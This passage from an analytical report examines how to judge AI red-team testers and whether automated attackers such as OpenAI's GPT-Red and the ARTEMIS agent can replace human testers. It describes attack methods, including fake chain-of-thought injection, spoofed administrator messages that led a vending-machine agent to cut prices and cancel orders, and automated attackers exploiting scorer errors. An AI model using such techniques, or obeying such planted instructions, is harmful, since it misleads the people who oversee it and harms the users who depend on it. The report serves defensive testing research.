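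Buyers can also judge testers by their past results. Beating hundreds of others in an open competition is hard to fake, although luck plays a part and the winning tricks may not apply to the buyer's product. Specialist firms find it harder to show their skill because clients usually keep the findings confidential. So do evaluators at Anthropic's lowest level, who need permission to publish. METR can build a public reputation from its work inside the company, but a smaller group doing narrow reviews may not be able to.

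A cheaper remedy is to require more detail in the report. If a tester has to state how many attempts they made, the company in the example can tell 299 attempts from 20. California's AB 1405 takes a step in this direction for audits by requiring an auditor's report to describe any gaps in the evidence and anything within its scope that the auditor didn't assess. Requiring more detail helps most when the tester knows what they left out.

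For testers who don't, a buyer could plant a flaw in a copy of the system and see whether they find it. The careful tester has a 95% chance of finding it and the careless one 18%, so a buyer who initially thought a tester equally likely to be either could be 84% sure that one who found the flaw was careful. Two independent successes would raise this to about 97%. But planting a realistic flaw takes knowledge the buyer lacks, so someone else, such as an insurer or a professional body, would probably have to run the trial.

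California's register won't test auditors' competence, because the law sets no exam. An auditor submits a business description of up to 500 words, a list of any certificates it holds and an account of the standards it applies. The state publishes these with a statement that registration is not an endorsement. Registered firms must assign people who together have the skills the audit needs, and members of the public can report misconduct. But a client that can't judge an audit is unlikely to notice that it was bad.

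Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards count as meeting the register's rules on independence and competence. Those standards require accountants to be competent for the work they accept, and accountants have long experience of checking a company's controls. But they have much less experience of checking whether an AI model can be fooled, so a buyer who wants to know that will still have to find out who does the testing and how.

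## Whether automated testing can make up for missing people

A company that can't find a good tester could use a program instead. Programs are well suited to the repetitive parts of testing, such as sending the 299 variants needed to be fairly sure of catching a planted message that works 1 time in 100. It is less clear whether they can do the parts that require knowledge of both threat models.

### How an automated tester works

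An automated tester uses the same loop as most adaptive attacks, in which a language model proposes an attack, gets a score and revises the attack. The operators of OpenAI's GPT-Red, for example, give it a goal, such as getting an assistant to send private data to an outside address, and one place to put its text, such as the body of an email. GPT-Red tries an attack on a copy of the target, gets back a transcript of what the target did, often with the probabilities the target gave to each token, and revises the attack. Automatic checks reject any attack that changes something a real attacker couldn't reach.

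OpenAI found that an attacker that could see its earlier results succeeded more often than one that made the same number of independent attempts, especially when both had many attempts. In one test, GPT-Red extracted a secret PIN by repeatedly splitting the possible numbers into groups and finding out which group contained the right one.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red and several defending models at the same time, against each other. GPT-Red earned a reward when an attack worked, and the defenders earned one for resisting it and finishing their original task. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks. With many defenders, it had to look for each one's weakness.

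Later in training, GPT-Red began using an attack that OpenAI calls a fake chain of thought. A chain of thought is the notes a model writes to itself while working on a problem. The attack plants text that imitates those notes, so the target treats the attacker's instructions as its own reasoning. OpenAI had said that earlier automated testers often repeated known strategies or produced new attacks that didn't work, so this was a clear advance. But other researchers discovered the same attack independently at about the same time. GPT-Red's more distinctive strength may be persistence. One of its creators, Dylan Hunn, says in MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) that it is better than a human tester at finding which version of an attack works best.

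### What people still have to decide

Before the loop starts, someone has to choose the threat model by deciding what the attacker controls, what counts as success and what the target's tools can do. For the email assistant, the program can find a message that steals a file if that is the goal and the test environment copies the real account's permissions. With an imitation mailbox and no shared files, it can only report that the model sometimes follows strangers' instructions, which is all the machine-learning specialist found. An automated tester can therefore connect a model flaw to a software flaw only if someone who knows conventional security has built the software flaw into the environment.

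GPT-Red made such a connection when OpenAI set it against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. The operators gave GPT-Red a description of the system, a simulation to practise on and three goals. It then got the real agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. Its messages included made-up data that marked them as coming from a trusted administrator. A conventional tester would probably recommend having ordinary software verify who sent each message.

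Someone also has to judge the harm, which a program can do easily for a stolen file but not for dangerous advice.

### Puzzles and a live network

Crucible is a free website of security puzzles, most of which require the user to get a language model to reveal a secret. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), who work for the company that runs the site, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 puzzles. When users automated at least some of their attempts at a puzzle, they solved it in 69.5% of cases, compared with 47.6% when they worked only by hand.

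Automation did better because it made far more attempts. The paper reports averages of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual session. These can't be per-session averages, because the 868 automated sessions alone would then contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the study's total. They match the total if they are per case. If so, automated users made about 680 attempts for each puzzle they solved, and manual users made about 17.

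Two puzzles show the difference between automated and human attackers. In one, a chatbot guarded a database table called "concessions". An automated attacker failed 613 times before mentioning "confessions" instead, and the chatbot revealed the table's contents while refusing to show them. In the other, a person got the secret in 12 attempts by asking for the answer to a riddle.

Automation may not fully explain the higher success rate. People who can write an attack program are probably more skilled and persistent than average, and anyone who gave up after three messages counts as a manual failure. The choice of puzzles doesn't seem to explain the gap, though. Based on the paper's rounded figures, manual users would still have solved only about 48% if they had tried the same mix of puzzles as automated users.

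Mulla and colleagues recommend combining human creativity with automation, but their results don't clearly support this. Users who combined the two solved the puzzle in 63.1% of cases, compared with 76.9% for those who relied entirely on automation. This isn't good evidence against combining the two either, because some of the first group may have turned to a program only after failing by hand.

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on a live university network of about 8,000 machines, which covered only the conventional threat model. The researchers paid ten professionals $2,000 each to look for flaws and gave the same task to several AI agents, including their own, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, one model supervises others that can investigate several machines at once, and a separate step checks each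 finding before submission.

The better version of ARTEMIS came second overall. Nine of its 11 findings were valid, while the professionals had between 3 and 13 valid findings each. The ranking gave more weight to severe and technically difficult flaws, but ARTEMIS would have come third by number of valid findings alone.

The $18 an hour in the study's abstract was the cost of a cheaper version, which came seventh and had only 6 valid findings out of 11. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about what the paper gives for a professional ($60). Neither version's cost includes the researcher who watched the agent at all times or the IT worker who monitored the network. At $60 an hour, one observer would roughly double the cost of the better version.

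ARTEMIS made some mistakes that a person would easily avoid. It reported successful logins when the server had only sent it back to the login page. It also had trouble using graphical interfaces, so it missed a serious flaw that 80% of the professionals found. But working from the command line let it break into an old server whose page would not load in the professionals' browsers.

These results come from a small sample and mid-2025 models, and agents have improved a great deal since. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites a benchmark in which leading models solved up to 61% of 70 puzzles about attacking AI systems. It proposes that an agent run the tests while a person sets the direction. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) tests two versions of a penetration-testing agent. The older one needs a person to describe what appears on the screen, while the newer one uses Claude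 Opus 4.8 and works by itself. The versions differ in both model and design, so the comparison can show how much agents have changed but not how much of the change is due to each.

### GPT-Red against human attackers

OpenAI's 2026 comparison of GPT-Red with people is more relevant to the shortage of model testers. The company recreated scenarios from the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported on, with GPT-5.1 as the target. OpenAI says GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and people in 13%.

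The 13% is probably the average success rate of human attacks, not the share of scenarios that at least one person beat, because OpenAI's technical paper describes a comparison of average success rates. The paper also reports that GPT-5.5, an ordinary model, roughly matched the people when it wrote a single attack without testing it. GPT-Red could test attacks on the target before submitting its final one. If every human attack had an independent 13% chance of success, there would be an 84% chance that at least one of 13 attacks worked. In practice, it would take more attacks to reach 84%, because people tend to fail on the same hard scenarios, but a large group could still beat far more than 13% of the scenarios.

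OpenAI says the result doesn't make GPT-Red universally better than people, who may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it wouldn't generate. GPT-Red also had less training on images, long conversations and jailbreaks than on other prompt injections.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The new model failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections and resisted every human attack saved from the competition, though those saved attacks are a static test set. In the Gray Swan results Anthropic published, GPT-5.6 Sol was barely harder to attack than GPT-5.5. Anthropic is a competitor and the tests differ, but the result suggests that GPT-Red missed attacks that others could find.

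### Errors in automatic scoring

An automated tester keeps whatever scores well, including results the scorer got wrong. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model had instructions never to output certain symbols, and the attacker asked it to reply in Chinese. The scoring program counted the Chinese characters as forbidden symbols and recorded a successful attack. OpenAI says its attackers commonly exploit ambiguous cases like this.

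Scoring is harder still for jailbreaks, where another language model usually judges whether a reply is harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes attacks on four open-weight models. The researchers used one judge to select replies that seemed harmful, then had people label 6,642 of them. By the paper's counts, people considered 5,205 of these, or 78%, harmless. (The paper reverses the percentages, but its description of the scores fits the counts.) The researchers then gave four other judges equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, and on average these judges did only slightly better than chance.

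More attempts make false alarms more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless replies, a program that collects 10,000 harmless replies will almost certainly get at least one flagged and report a successful attack. In one comparison, an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request appeared to be the most successful, but it was the least successful after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

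Judges are probably more reliable than this in ordinary use, since the study left out the many refusals that any judge would classify correctly. In a small study in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), four judges agreed with human labels between 69% and 90% of the time. The HarmBench judge, which appears in both papers, was right at least 82% of the time in the CASCADE study but only 45% of the time on one set of replies in the other. A company therefore can't assume that a judge that worked well in one test will work well in the next.

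*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) found, in experiments with smaller models, that a jailbreak's reported success rate can depend more on the judge scoring it than on the attack. It proposes replacing the single judgement with several simpler tasks, which reduces false alarms but misses some real jailbreaks. Prompt injections are often easier to score because a program can check whether the assistant opened a file or sent a message.

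Zhang and colleagues make a broader case for keeping people involved. They point out that red teaming has no standard definition of success, so someone has to decide what a score means. They compare red teaming with content moderation, where automated systems removed pictures of women breastfeeding but failed to detect hate speech during the crisis in Myanmar. In their view, automation should help testers become more skilled, for example by generating variations on prompts that experts have written. Their argument rests on an analogy rather than an experiment, and it applies better to harms that depend on social context than to the theft of a file.

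### Why the comparisons disagree

The comparisons differ mainly in what they count.

| Comparison | Programs | People | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mulla and colleagues | 69.5% | 47.6% | Cases in which a user solved a puzzle |
| Nasr and colleagues | 69% | 100% | Scenarios that one run of a program beat, or that anyone in a crowd beat |
| Lin and colleagues | 9 | 3 to 13 | Valid flaws that the better ARTEMIS or one professional found |
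| OpenAI | 84% | 13% | Attacks that worked after practice, or (probably) average human attacks |

People look best when a crowd gets credit for its best member, and worst when the figure is an average over everyone's attempts.

The type of target also matters. A puzzle suits a program because finding the secret proves that the attack worked, and trying hundreds of small variations may be enough to find it. A new defence may require an idea that isn't a variation on any attack the program already uses. Nasr and colleagues saw no completely new strategy from their search program, though GPT-Red's fake chain of thought suggests that newer attackers are less limited.

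Checking findings by hand also makes programs look less impressive. Lin and colleagues checked the findings with the university's IT staff, so ARTEMIS's false alarms lowered its score. An automatic judge might have counted some of those false alarms as successes.

### What automation does to the shortage

Automation will probably replace some routine testers. Gig workers who try simple attacks for a fee are the most likely to be replaced, since GPT-5.5 could match the average human attack without practice. In another of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-Red on the easier of ten data-theft tasks but stopped making progress on the harder ones. A company can therefore automate a lot of simple testing with a model it can already buy.

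Other companies can't buy GPT-Red, because OpenAI keeps it internal so that attackers don't get it. Few could build their own, because training it took about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. Replacing routine testers with automated tools could also make experts scarcer later, because people learn from routine work. The fall in junior hiring might have the same effect.

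There is stronger evidence that automation makes people who can check its findings more valuable. Suppose a program flags 1,000 replies, of which 22% are really harmful, and a person needs 15 minutes to check each one. Finding the 220 harmful replies takes 250 hours, or more than six weeks of full-time work. If 80% of the flagged replies were harmful, finding 220 would take only about 69 hours. Better scoring would save much of that expert time, but until it improves, a company that automates its attacks may only move the shortage of people from testing to checking.

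Experts can also make the tools more productive. When Lin and colleagues gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws that people had found and it had missed, it found all four with enough help. Its main difficulty was recognising where to look, not carrying out the attack. One expert directing several agents might do the work of several testers. But cheaper testing will also lead more companies to test, which would create more findings to check.

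Attackers can use the same methods. Lin and colleagues released ARTEMIS's code publicly because they judged that the benefit to defenders outweighed a small additional risk. In *The Evolving Role of the Red Team*, Fabian (2026), who heads Google's red teams, expects ransomware groups to adopt AI agents readily because they value speed and volume over precision. He thinks attackers with a specific target will hesitate to risk hard-won access on an unpredictable agent. He also predicts that within 6 to 12 months, open-weight models will match the hacking abilities that the leading models had in August 2026. However, he says there is little concrete intelligence so far on what real attackers are building.

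He advises red teams to automate one part of a manual exercise at a time, such as scanning a network, and then join the parts into one that imitates an attacker's agent. Manual exercises can't show whether a company would catch an intruder that reaches its goal before an analyst reads the first alert. For Google's red teams, automation therefore adds a new kind of attacker to imitate, which gives skilled testers more work.

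Even if both sides have the same tools, defenders could gain more from them. Anderson's calculation favoured the attacker partly because the two sides found flaws independently. If they run the same program on the same product, they will tend to find the same flaws, and the developer can run it first and for longer. But the developer has to test its own product, because OpenAI found that attacks developed against one model didn't always work on others. It also has to act on the results before an attacker's program finds the same flaw, which is easier when the flaw is an excess permission than when it is a weakness in the model.
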